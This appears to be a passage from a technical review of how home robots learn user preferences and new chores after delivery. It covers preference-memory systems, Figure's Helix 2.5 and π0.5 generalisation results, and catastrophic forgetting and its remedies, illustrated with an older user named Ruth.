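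Liang and colleagues support the loop with two propositions. Proposition 1 covers out-of-date notes. Suppose the robot is never unsure, and the person's preferences change at most K times in T rounds. If the robot gets no corrections after acting, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T. If it updates its notes at the first mistake after each change, it makes at most K mistakes.

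In the proof, the person's preference changes once, say from tea to coffee, on a random day, and nothing in the kitchen or the request reveals the change. The robot learns nothing about when the change happens, so on day t of T, tea is wrong with probability t/T and coffee with probability (T − t)/T. The best it can do is serve the drink more likely to be right, which is tea for the first half of the period and coffee for the second. Its expected mistakes still add up to about T/4, or about 91 over 365 breakfasts.

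Proposition 2 is about incomplete notes. Preferences now stay fixed, but a fraction γ of the T rounds are ambiguous, meaning that even the best guess fails with a probability of at least ε₀. A robot that never asks will make at least ε₀γT mistakes on average. Suppose instead that it asks k questions in each ambiguous round, each with m possible answers, and that every answer cuts the probability of a wrong choice to at most 1/m of what it was. It will then make at most γT/mᵏ mistakes on average. If 146 of 365 breakfasts are ambiguous and the best guess is wrong half the time, a robot that never asks gets 73 of them wrong on average. If it asks two questions about each ambiguous breakfast, each with three possible answers, it gets at most about 16 wrong on average.

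Together the two results limit the total to roughly K + γT/mᵏ. Liang and colleagues note that the second term nearly disappears if k grows with the logarithm of T. Over a year of breakfasts, a robot using three-way questions would have to ask six before each ambiguous breakfast, which hardly anyone would tolerate. The agent in Liang and colleagues' experiments could ask only one question.

The proofs also assume that people answer truthfully and that their corrections identify the right action. "Not that" would identify it if the cupboard held only tea and coffee, but not if it also held cocoa and juice.

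### Could the robot just ask again?

Liang and colleagues conclude from Proposition 1 that feedback after acting is necessary when preferences change. But the proof concerns a robot that asks only when it is unsure, and this robot never asks because it is never unsure. A robot that checked on a schedule, however sure it was, would also discover the change.

Suppose Ruth changes her breakfast drink 4 times in 365 breakfasts. A robot that asks about it every tenth day asks 36 questions. If a change comes the morning after a question, Ruth gets nine wrong breakfasts before the next question, so four changes can cause up to 36 wrong breakfasts, or about 18 if they fall on random days. If the robot asks nothing and Ruth corrects its first mistake after each change, she gets about 4 wrong breakfasts.

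Changing the interval doesn't solve the problem, because asking less often means more wrong breakfasts. If the robot asks every n days, it asks roughly 365/n questions a year, and Ruth gets about 2(n − 1) wrong breakfasts on average. Asking every morning means 365 questions and no wrong breakfasts. If a wrong breakfast bothers her as much as ten questions, the best interval is about four days, which still means 91 questions and 6 wrong breakfasts. The drink is also only one preference, and if the robot checked fifty of them every tenth day, it would average five questions a day. Andriella and colleagues say it is unclear whether people stay engaged with this kind of feedback over time.

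So a robot can detect a change without corrections, but corrections make it much less trouble for Ruth, provided that she makes them. If she speaks up about only half of her wrong breakfasts, she gets two of them on average after each change, for a total of 8. If she mentions one in ten, the total rises to about 40, and the ten-day schedule works better. Asking first is also the only sensible policy when a single mistake is too many, as with a drink that could interfere with her medicine. Otherwise, a robot could save its questions for mornings when something has happened, such as a spill or a cup that comes back full.

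### PAHF with simulated users

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on household tasks with 40 users and on online shopping with 20. The users were language models, each with a written list of preferences. In the household test, the agent was another language model, which read a description of the scene and picked one of four written actions, without a physical robot to carry them out.

The test had four phases. In the first, the agent started with no notes and learned from the users' feedback. In the second, it handled new tasks without feedback. In the third, it was given the same scenes and requests as in the first, but the users' preferences had changed. The fourth phase tested it again without feedback. Each phase had 1,200 tasks, 30 for each household user. The table gives the success rates in the second and fourth phases, in per cent.

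| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as the household scores after the change, but the table lists them as the scores before the change, so the text appears to be wrong.

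In the household test, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the preference change than an agent with no memory at all. Once it had written a confident note, it stopped asking and kept applying the note, much as Proposition 1 predicts. When Liang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1, this agent stayed at about 35% after the preference change, while the agent with corrections alone improved to 77.1%.

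In shopping, the agent with questions alone improved from 34.4% to 56.0%. Each purchase depended on three product features, and the agent could ask about only one at a time, so its notes may still have had gaps when the preferences changed. It may then have kept asking and learned the new preferences in the process. This explanation would fit Proposition 1, which covers only a robot with no uncertainty left. It also suggests that an agent with incomplete notes can notice a change that one with complete notes would miss.

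Questions were most useful at the start, when the agent had no notes. An agent that can't ask then has to guess, and in one published example it brings a herbal-tea drinker coffee because coffee is popular. After the preferences changed, questions added little to corrections in the household test. The gap between 68.3% and 68.8% is within the uncertainty the paper reports for each figure, which is more than a point. In the shopping test, the gap was 3.4 points, which is more convincing.

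The simulated changes were more drastic than most real ones. In the household test, Liang and colleagues reversed all of each user's preferences, so someone who took herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink, and things that had belonged on high shelves belonged on low ones. The new preferences also seem to have been easier to guess, since the agent without memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8%.

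The simulated users were also unusually cooperative. In the published examples, a user who gets the wrong drink explains that she used to prefer herbal tea and now prefers coffee, whereas Ruth might just leave the cup on the table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF cannot handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

### Other rules for memory: CarryOn and AdaHome

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what should enter the memory. CarryOn is a planning and safety system built around a VLA whose weights stay fixed. It keeps a text file for each user, and a language model adds only facts that it predicts will hold in future sessions. The model records a request to cook two eggs from now on, but not a request for no salt this time. In one example, Bob mentions that he takes his charger everywhere and that he has to leave by five today, and the model records only the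 fact about the charger. A new value for a stored fact replaces the old one, and a current request overrides the file for that task only. The model would therefore not record Ruth's glass of water before the dentist.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. A user mentioned a preference in conversation, the researchers restarted the program, and the user then asked only for a sandwich. The system chose the right step 24 times out of 24. After another conversation, in which the user described a change in diet, it chose correctly 20 times out of 24. A sandwich takes three or four steps, such as adding the lettuce, so each test covered eight sandwiches at most. The scores also measure only whether the system chose the right step, which is easier than carrying it out.

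In a second test, which involved two users with different habits, the robot had to pack things for an outing. It got all 16 steps right with one user's profile in memory, and 16 of 18 with both. CarryOn puts every user's profile into the planner's input and instructs the planner to use only the facts about the person speaking. It assumes the speaker is whoever last gave a name. If Ruth introduces herself and Sam then says that he always wants his coffee strong, the robot could store that as Ruth's preference.

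A language model's reading of a single sentence thus decides what CarryOn remembers. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, rely on repeated choices instead. AdaHome is a smart-home assistant that controls lights, heaters and other devices with a small language model on a local computer. When someone asks for something vague, such as "movie night", it proposes settings and stores whatever the person confirms or corrects. For the next such request, it retrieves up to ten similar past ones and gives each a weight

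w = s³ · e^(−0.1d),

where s is the similarity between the two requests and d is the age of the old one in days. The weight halves about every seven days. The estimated probability that the person wants a device on is the weighted share of past occasions on which it was on.

Although AdaHome doesn't make tea, its rule would work for Ruth's breakfast. Suppose the robot retrieves her last ten breakfasts, all with the same request, and serves tea whenever its estimate for tea is above 50%. After nine teas and then one coffee, the estimate is still about 85%, so the robot brings tea the next morning. It switches after the fourth coffee in a row, when the estimate falls to 48%. PAHF and CarryOn would switch after one clear remark. AdaHome's rule is slower but less likely to mistake a passing wish for a lasting one.

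Lim and colleagues tested AdaHome on 30 scripted sequences of eight requests each. The preference stayed the same in some sequences, changed temporarily in others, and changed permanently in the rest. They compared AdaHome with a simpler system that retrieves similar past requests and relies on the language model to interpret them.

| Measure | AdaHome | Retrieval only |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice when nothing changed | 87.5% | 52.5% |
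| Return to the old preference after a brief deviation | 80% | 10% |
| Adoption of a lasting new preference | 100% | 30% |
| Average requests needed to adopt it | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The simpler system tended to overwrite an established preference after a single exception. AdaHome avoided most of these errors, but its delay was about half a request longer. But the test is small. If the three patterns had equal numbers of sequences, the 80% means eight sequences out of ten. Lim and colleagues wrote the sequences themselves, the method handles only devices that are on or off, and nobody has yet used it at home for months.

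One of the scripts also blurs the distinction between a brief deviation and a preference that depends on context, which matters for Ruth. The user normally wants only the heater on for a cosy evening, but one evening she mentions a headache and wants the light off as well. The script treats this as a brief deviation, after which AdaHome should go back to normal. But she may want the light off whenever she has a headache. AdaHome reduces each request to one or two words before comparing it with others, so it is likely to lose the mention of the headache.

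Neither rule would handle Ruth's tremor well. If she says "no tea today" on every bad morning, CarryOn could treat each remark as a one-time wish and might still list tea in her file after a month of refusals. AdaHome would stop bringing tea after four bad mornings in a row, and then bring the wrong drink when her hands were steady again. PAHF could store the condition, but only if she explained it. No test of these systems includes a user whose abilities decline, and none of the three has a way to find out whether Ruth would drink her tea from the mug with the lid.

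## How continual learning differs from training once

PAHF, CarryOn and AdaHome can record that Ruth now wants coffee, but they can't teach a robot to make it. If the robot's policy has never learned to press down the plunger of a cafetière, remembering her preference correctly won't give it that skill. Whether it can learn the skill in her kitchen depends on whether and how its weights are updated after delivery.

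In one-off training, nothing happens to them. The developers collect a dataset, look for the weights θ that give the lowest loss on it, test the result and ship it. The robot then uses the same θ on its thousandth morning as on its first. In continual learning, which many researchers call lifelong learning, the weights go on changing while the robot works. If eₜ stands for everything the robot experiences on day t, including Ruth's comments, then

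θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, eₜ),

where U is an update rule, such as an hour of extra training overnight. The aim is for the robot to gain new abilities and keep its old ones. An update can also damage skills that have nothing to do with the new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Developers who train a robot once can choose their data and shuffle it, so that porridge, dishes and laundry are evenly mixed. A robot that learns in a home gets its data in the order events happen. Ruth's robot might see forty ordinary breakfasts, then a week of Christmas baking, then nothing for two weeks while she is in hospital. Its weights also affect what data it collects, since a robot that never touches the cafetière gets no data about plungers. Because its actions shape its data, the robot can seek out useful experience, as Mendez Mendez points out in *Embodied lifelong learning for decision making*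 (2023), an essay on the blog of an MIT research group. For example, it could practise on an empty cafetière while Ruth naps.

People test a fixed model before relying on it. Continual learning has no separate test phase, because the robot learns while it works, and each chore tests what it learned from earlier ones. Suppose a fixed robot gets breakfast right on 80% of mornings. A learning robot tries out new movements, so it starts at 70%, improves steadily to 95% by day 100 and stays there. Over a year, Ruth gets about 31 bad breakfasts from the learning robot and 73 from the fixed one. But the learning robot is less reliable for the first 40 days, and its total of bad breakfasts stays higher until day 80. Real progress would also be less steady, since a bad update one night would spoil breakfast the next morning.

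Laboratory studies of continual learning usually simplify all this by training a model on a series of separate datasets, one per task, then testing it on every task to see how much it has kept. Mendez Mendez describes a long-running debate about this setup. It is practical and gives clear scores, but a home robot never has to recognise a plate as an isolated task. It has to make dinner, which combines that skill with many others. He suggests training the robot on small tasks such as plate recognition but judging it only by how well it handles people's requests.

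### Other ways to keep a robot up to date

Makers have several ways to widen what a robot can do or fit it to a household without continual learning. They can train it once on many tasks by mixing recordings of, say, fifty chores into a single dataset. They can also fine-tune the model once at installation. A technician could spend a day in Ruth's kitchen recording demonstrations with her stove and cups, then fine-tune the model on those recordings, after which the weights stay fixed.

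The maker can also train new weights at headquarters periodically and send them to all its customers. Helix 02, an earlier model from Figure, learns new household tasks when the company adds training data, according to Sacra's investor profile *figure ai*. These updates change the weights during the robot's life, but the maker decides when to train and on what data, and Ruth's household is one among thousands. Finally, the maker can leave the weights unchanged and give the model a preference memory, as CarryOn does.

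| Method | When the weights change | What it can change for Ruth | What it can't change for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on many tasks at once | Only before delivery | The range of chores on the first day | Anything that comes up later |
| One fine-tuning at installation | Once, on the first day | How well the robot handles her stove, cupboards and cups as they are that day | A new stove, a new chore, a worse tremor |
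| Periodic updates from the maker | At intervals, for all customers alike | Chores that many customers want, such as making coffee | Needs that few other customers share |
| Fixed model with a preference memory | Never | Which drink, which cup and which side of the table, from the next request on | Movements that the policy hasn't learned |
| Continual learning | During use | In principle all of the above, including new movements | Nothing in principle, though an update may spoil a chore that worked yesterday |

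Real systems may combine several of these. Mendez Mendez wants robots to start from a large pretrained model, specialise in their own user's needs and send what they learn to a shared system that other robots can draw on. If Ruth's robot learns to use the cafetière through continual learning, a robot across town could then receive that skill as a maker's update and make coffee without practising.

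Researchers also differ on which changes count as learning. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "self-evolution" for lasting changes that come from the robot's own experience and that the robot has some way to initiate. They include changes to memory, so a robot that only rewrites its notes about its user could qualify, even if its weights never change. They write that continual learning, by contrast, mainly updates the weights.

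### The argument that training once is not enough

Mendez Mendez argues that robots should keep learning while in use by ruling out the alternatives. A robot that learned each new chore from scratch would throw away everything it already knew about plates, physics and the home. Training it on all chores together would avoid this, but nobody can list in advance every chore an owner will ask for.

He then considers pretraining on an enormous dataset, which he expects to be part of any solution. But pretraining assumes that the distribution of situations stays the same. People's wants, their homes and the robot's body all change, so a model that fits the world when it is trained will fit it a little less well each year.

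Even if the world never changed, he adds, the model would make mistakes. He gives the example of GPT-4, then the leading language model, which often failed despite training on far more data than any robot. A robot in a home gets feedback on its failures from people and its surroundings, and could use it to avoid repeating them. He concludes that a robot has to learn in the home to stay useful for long.

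The facts in this argument are hard to dispute, but they don't fully support its conclusion. Ruth's new stove is a reason for continual learning only if the robot can't already work an unfamiliar stove. Her switch from tea to coffee has to be stored somewhere, but a line in a text file may be enough. And when the robot makes mistakes, its maker could send out a better model trained elsewhere. How much continual learning is needed therefore depends on how well fixed models work in homes that weren't in their training data, and there was little evidence on that in 2023.

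### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

The best evidence now comes from Figure, which published *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, a post about a new model for its humanoids, on 17 September 2026. Figure's chief executive wrote on X the same day that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were working in them "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026).

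"Zero-shot" here means that the homes and objects were new to the model, though Figure had fine-tuned it for each chore on recordings from other places. Each chore had its own set of weights, which stayed the same in all 30 homes, as Park (2026) explains in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, an account on a Korean programmers' forum. Figure set aside the test toys, towels and bedding beforehand, and an AI model and then a person checked that none appeared in the chore recordings. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces were already in each home. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap and messed up the bed.

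The main experiment compared a version of the model pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday activities, with a version that started from random weights. Everything else was identical, including the recordings of the chores.

| Chore | Condition for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
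| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making the bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the version without Index, but the counts in its chart work out to 8.3%. With either number, the difference between the two versions is far too large to be due to chance.

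According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the rules in advance and had the trials scored blind. The robot got at most one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and the corners of a folded towel had to lie within an inch of each other. There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. A robot that put away 13 toys and left one under the sofa therefore failed, even though most parents would accept that result. If the robot's success with each toy is independent of the others, a 40% success rate with 14 toys means that it handled about 94% of the toys correctly (0.94¹⁴ ≈ 0.4).

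Other results in Figure's post also support training elsewhere. On one task, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of a Helix 02 policy that had learned from data collected where it was tested. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and none from the 30 homes. It also recovered from some of its mistakes, for example by stepping back to get a better position or walking round the bed to fix a badly placed fold. This is encouraging given the earlier finding that small errors compound when a robot can't correct them.

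Figure expects more data to help further. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest, and found that their error in predicting the next movement fell steadily with each doubling. It forecast the error of the largest run almost exactly from the smaller ones. The supply of data is also growing quickly. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that the app people use to contribute had 264,000 downloads in 108 countries and took in 30 minutes of video every second. Each 1,000 hours of recordings contain 116 different places and 1,146 different objects, which is more variety than any single household could offer a robot in a lifetime.

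So a defender of one-off training can argue that Ruth's robot should learn in other people's homes, which provide more data than hers, and that the maker can test the result before it reaches her kitchen. Ruth would also avoid the bad first weeks when a robot is still learning in her home. If 56% isn't good enough, the maker can collect more video.

These results call for caution, partly because they are company figures without independent peer review, as Gulf News notes. The version without Index is also a weak baseline. It was trained only on the recordings of the chores, whereas most VLAs start from a network already trained on a large amount of pictures and text. The comparison therefore shows that Index helps, but not that it helps more than the usual pretraining would. The steady fall in prediction error may not mean that the robot completes more chores, since a policy can predict nearly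 every movement correctly and still fail the chore. Figure also tested only three chores, none of which involves heat, liquids or a person.

Rented homes may also be easier than lived-in ones. 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a mostly favorable Chinese commentary, mentions Lego on the carpet, charging cables in the sofa and toys that a child has just piled up in the way. Its author wants to see ten or twelve chores at 80% to 90% before calling the robots nearly ready for homes. Figure doesn't claim to have reached that level, and Market Business News reports the company's caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

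### π0.5 and recordings from other homes

Physical Intelligence tested which training data help π0.5 in new surroundings by retraining the model with one kind of data left out at a time. The full version followed 94% of instructions in situations outside its training distribution. The rate fell to 80% without pictures and text from the web, to 67% without recordings from other types of robot, and to 33% without recordings of stationary robots in many other homes.

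These figures show how often the robot did what the instruction asked for, which is easier than finishing the job properly. Data from other homes also helped the robot finish the job. When Physical Intelligence measured success in familiar situations, the rate was 83% for the full model and 57% for the model trained without that data. The results date from April 2025, and the company has built newer models since. Like Figure's results, which came from different robots and different data, they suggest that a model trained on data from more homes has less to learn in a new one.

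### Unfamiliar rooms and changing wants

All this weakens the claim that robots must learn in use because homes differ from one another and change over time. A policy that can make a bed in a room it has never seen should also be able to make Ruth's bed after she has moved the wardrobe. The evidence doesn't cover wear in the robot's body, because Figure didn't test for it and video of human hands doesn't show worn gripper pads.

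Unforeseen requests also remain a problem. Helix 2.5 needed recordings of each of its three chores, and the trials included no others. A robot trained the same way would be no better prepared to descale Ruth's kettle than the one in the earlier example. But if many customers want their kettles descaled, the maker can record that chore elsewhere and send out an update. Ruth would have to wait for the update, but nobody would have to teach the robot in her kitchen.

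The evidence has almost no bearing on what one person wants. In all 30 homes in Figure's trials, a bed counted as finished when the pillows and duvet lay at its head. Nobody was going to sleep in those beds. Ruth might want the duvet folded back halfway, because she can't lift it on evenings when she is stiff. A robot that folded it that way would have failed Figure's test.

More data can't fix this. Suppose 60% of people want their pillows flat and 40% want them propped against the headboard, and that nothing in the room shows which. The best that a fixed policy can do is to lay them flat everywhere, which is wrong in 40% of homes. In general, its error rate in a given situation can't be lower than

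1 − maxₐ p(a | o, ℓ),

where p(a | o, ℓ) is the share of people who would want the movement a, given the same scene and the same request. Another million hours of video would give the maker a more exact estimate of the 40%, but the robot would still get the pillows wrong just as often.

### A fixed model with a memory

The error in the pillow example comes from missing information, so the robot can avoid it by having that information when it acts. If its preference memory contains "Ruth likes her pillows propped up", the same fixed weights can produce the right movement for her and a different one for her neighbour. When she changes her mind, the robot replaces the note without changing the weights. Mendez Mendez is right that a model that stays exactly as it was on delivery cannot handle changing preferences, but for many preferences updating the notes is enough.

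This only works if the policy follows the note. The models that ignored changed instructions in the LIBERO tests would ignore a note about pillows too. Newer models can take prompts that describe how to do a task as well as what to do, which should make them easier to steer with notes. CarryOn's sandwich trials are encouraging but limited evidence, because a robot arm has few ways to assemble toast and ham.

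The policy must also be able to do what the note describes. If Ruth's tremor gets so bad that she wants the robot to hold the cup to her lips, it has to tilt the cup as she drinks and stop when her head moves. A note can get the robot to go slowly, but it can't supply that skill. The maker might add it in an update, since many people with Parkinson's disease need the same help. A fixed model with a memory and regular updates could then cover most of what Ruth asks for, which makes it a stronger alternative to continual learning than one-off training alone.

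Training once works least well for failures that are peculiar to one household. Helix 2.5 made the bed in 67% of trials, but that average could describe two very different situations. The robot may have had about a two-thirds chance of success on every trial in every home, or it may have succeeded every time in 20 homes and never in the other 10. Adcock and a colleague say that the robot succeeded at something in every home, according to 凤凰网, but with about 14 trials per home across the three chores, this could be true in either case. If failures are random, Ruth can tell the robot to try again. If the robot fails because her bed stands in an alcove, then with fixed weights it will keep failing until an update happens to cover beds in alcoves.

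A robot that learned from its failures in Ruth's bedroom might solve the problem within a week, so Mendez Mendez's argument from mistakes is still strong here. The maker needn't retrain the whole model. Nguyen and colleagues find that researchers increasingly put what a robot learns after delivery into small add-on modules and leave the main weights alone. Ruth's robot could get one such module for the alcove. If the module made the robot worse at something else, the maker could remove it and return the robot to how it was the previous week.

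## Learning new chores without losing old ones

Learning to make coffee can make a robot worse at making porridge because the same neural network weights contribute to every movement. Changing those weights to improve one movement usually alters others.

### How an update damages an old chore

A toy policy with two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. When the robot stirs porridge, it pushes with a force of w₁, and the right force is 2. When it presses down the plunger of a cafetière, it pushes with a force of w₁ + w₂, and the right force is 6. The losses are

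L(porridge) = (w₁ − 2)²,

L(coffee) = (w₁ + w₂ − 6)².

1. After training on porridge, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 0. The robot stirs perfectly but presses the plunger with a force of only 2.
2. The developers now train it on coffee alone. At each step they compute the gradient of the coffee loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect that loss. Both weights contribute equally to the force on the plunger, so both rise by the same amount.
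3. Training ends at w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 2. The force on the plunger is 6, and the coffee loss is zero.
4. The robot now stirs with a force of 4, twice what it should be, and the porridge loss has gone from 0 to 4.

The weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 4 would have worked for both chores. Training did not find them because the coffee recordings contain no information about porridge. So a network can forget a skill even when it has enough capacity for both.

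The surest protection for the porridge is to freeze both weights, but then the robot never learns to make coffee. Researchers call this tension the stability–plasticity dilemma, where stability means keeping old abilities and plasticity means being able to gain new ones. (The old abilities at risk include safety behaviour, such as stopping when a hand comes close.)

### Measuring what a robot has forgotten

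Let c(k, j) be the success rate on chore j just after the robot has learned chore k. After K chores,

final average success = (1/K) · Σ c(K, j), summed over all K chores,

backward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ [c(K, j) − c(j, j)], summed over all chores but the last.

Suppose Ruth's robot learns to make porridge, then do the dishes, then make coffee. Its success rates are 90%, 80% and 70% just after it learns each chore, and 60%, 75% and 70% after it has learned all three. Its final average success rate is 68.3%. Success has fallen by 30 points on porridge and 5 on dishes, so backward transfer is (−30 − 5)/2 = −17.5 points. The formula leaves out coffee because the robot learned it last and has had no chance to forget it.

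Backward transfer alone can mislead, because a robot that never learns anything scores 0, which indicates no net forgetting. It also doesn't show that nearly all of the loss comes from porridge, which Ruth eats every day.

Some papers instead report negative backward transfer, which reverses the sign, so that a positive number means forgetting, and averages the loss after every later chore. If the porridge rate fell from 90% to 70% after the dishes and 60% after the coffee, the average loss for porridge is 25 points, and the overall figure is 15. Numbers from papers that use different measures are therefore only roughly comparable.

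### Replay, weight penalties and added modules

Replay mixes stored recordings of old chores into the training for a new one. In the toy example, this means minimising the sum of the two losses, which gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 4.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, used replay on real robot arms. They collected 500 demonstrations of each one-armed task and kept a store of 100, divided equally among the old tasks, so by the fifth task it held 25 demonstrations of each of the four earlier ones. One training batch in five came from the store. The robot lost 21.1 points on old tasks when only one batch in twenty came from the store. When half of them did, its performance on old tasks improved by 8.7 points, but it learned new tasks less well, as the stability–plasticity dilemma would predict.

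A weight penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for old chores. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its loss is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old chore, and λ sets how strict the penalty is. The importance Fᵢ is the average, over the old recordings, of the squared slope of log π(a | o, ℓ) with respect to that weight. It is large if a small change in the weight would alter the robot's movements a lot. In the toy example, w₂ has no effect on stirring, so its importance is zero. The penalty keeps w₁ near 2, and w₂ rises to 4. Real networks are harder to protect this way, because their weights work in combination while the penalty treats each one separately.

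The developers can also freeze the model and train a small added module. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which replaces a table of weights W₀ with

W = W₀ + BA.

W₀ stays fixed, and only the two thin tables B and A change. If W₀ is 2,000 by 2,000, and B and A share an inner dimension of 10, the module has 40,000 weights, compared with 4 million in W₀.

Training a new module leaves old chores fully protected only if the robot switches that module off while doing them. If the robot trains one module on chore after chore, those chores all share its weights, and new training can still overwrite old skills. Giving each chore its own module prevents this, but the robot then has to pick the right module for every request, and what it learns about cups in one chore doesn't help it in the next.

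Nguyen and colleagues describe a compromise called SkillsCrafter, in which one part of each module holds what the skills have in common and training keeps the other part from overlapping with earlier skills. Across 18 skills, it succeeded 52.0% of the time with 16.0% forgetting, compared with 50.0% and 20.8% for the best rival way of combining modules.

The estimates below are for a model the size of π0.5, which has about 2.7 billion weights. They assume two bytes per stored number and modules with 1% as many weights as the model.

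| Remedy | Storage | Computing | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Under 1 GB for 100 demonstrations | A quarter more training steps per chore | Video of old chores, for as long as the robot goes on learning |
| Weight penalty | About 11 GB for the old weights and their importance | One extra pass over the recordings of each finished chore | No recordings after training |
| One module per chore | About 54 MB per chore | The whole model still has to run, but few weights change | No recordings after training |

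The figures for replay come from Zhu and colleagues, whose 4,000 demonstrations take up 35 GB. They trained on eight data-centre processors with 96 GB of memory each, far more than a robot could carry, so Ruth's robot would probably have to send its recordings elsewhere for training. With replay, that could mean sending out old videos of her in her dressing gown every time it learns a new chore.

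### Resistant or forgetful? Two findings from 2026

Two papers from this year seem to disagree about how badly vision-language-action models (VLAs) forget. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on four LIBERO sets of ten simulated tasks, one task after another. When they stored about 20% of each old task's data, π0 gained an average of 1.6 points on old tasks and GR00T lost 2.7. Three small policies without robot pretraining lost 13 to 25 points under the same conditions.

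Zhu and colleagues instead report "severe catastrophic forgetting". They trained π0.5 without replay on five real-world tasks with a one-armed robot, one after another: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. Each attempt earned up to 100 points, with partial credit for intermediate steps. After training on the fifth task, the robot scored 20 for the bowls and 0 for the cup. Across five two-armed tasks, scores on the earlier ones fell by an average of 68.6 points.

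Both papers also varied the size of the store. The table shows the average points lost on old tasks, with a minus sign for a gain. The simulated figures are averages over the four LIBERO sets, except in the first row, which covers two.

| Store, as both papers label it | π0, simulated | GR00T N1.5, simulated | π0.5, real, one-armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 75.5 | 81.0 |
| 0.2% | 57.0 | 75.2 | 9.0 |
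| 2% | 14.5 | 26.9 | −0.3 |
| 20% | −1.6 | 2.7 | −1.5 |

Without replay, all three models lose most of what they had learned, but with the largest store they keep nearly all of it. The papers therefore agree on the main point, and the conflict between them is smaller than their titles and summaries suggest. Liu and colleagues call VLAs resistant to forgetting because they need less replay than small policies, while Zhu and colleagues call the forgetting severe in a robot that gets no replay.

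Zhu and colleagues argue that real-world data cause more forgetting than simulations have shown. The first row only weakly supports this, because the gap between the models is modest and the two papers measure forgetting differently. π0.5 also forgets badly in simulation. In *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained it on five LIBERO tasks in a row without replay. It then succeeded in 96% of attempts at the newest task and 1% of attempts at the earlier four.

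The papers differ most when the store is small, where the real robot forgets less. One reason is that 0.2% represents different amounts of data: Liu and colleagues kept ten separate moments of each old task, while Zhu and colleagues kept one whole demonstration, which contains hundreds of moments at 30 pictures a second. Partial credit also makes the real robot's measured losses smaller. But these differences may not explain everything, because Zhao and colleagues also stored one whole demonstration per task, and their robot succeeded in only 43% of attempts at old tasks.

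Liu and colleagues write that vision-language-action models (VLAs) often forget nothing when a replay buffer keeps 2% of the earlier training data. Their tables support this only for π0 on one LIBERO set, where the loss of 4.3 points is within the margin of error. In the other cases, the loss ranged from 12 to 53 points.

Weight penalties did poorly in both simulated studies. Elastic weight consolidation, one such penalty, reduced π0's forgetting on one LIBERO set from 69.6 to 60.8 points and made almost no difference to GR00T's. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it raised success on old tasks from 1% to 4%. Freezing most of the model didn't prevent forgetting either. Liu and colleagues froze the parts of GR00T that process images and language and trained only the part that produces movements, but without replay it still forgot more than π0 did.

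Pretraining did make forgotten skills easier to recover. When Liu and colleagues retrained π0 on a task it had lost, it needed 6% to 11% of the original training steps to regain its best success rate. A small policy, though, needed more steps than it had the first time on three of the four LIBERO sets. Ruth's robot might therefore quickly relearn how to make porridge after a bad update. However, the retraining used all the original recordings of the task, so someone would have to keep those recordings or record the task again.

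### Why the order of chores matters

With the largest store, Zhu and colleagues' robot finished the five one-armed tasks with an average score of 97.2. A robot that trained on all five at once for the same number of steps averaged 82.6, although most of the gap comes from the button task.

But this success depended on which task came first. In *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same replay and the same tasks in a different order, and the final average dropped to 45.7. On the two-armed tasks it dropped from 97.2 to 68.0. Backward transfer stayed close to zero both times, so the robot did worse because it learned the later tasks badly, not because it forgot the early ones.

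The cause was the scaling of the joint movements. Before training, developers rescale each joint's movements so that most values lie between −1 and 1. Here the scale came from the first task and never changed. In the new order, the first one-armed task was pressing a button, which needs only small movements of some joints. Suppose a joint turns by at most 1 degree per step for the button and by up to 10 degrees for the bowls. On the button's scale, the largest bowl movement has a value of 10, far outside the range the model has learned to produce.

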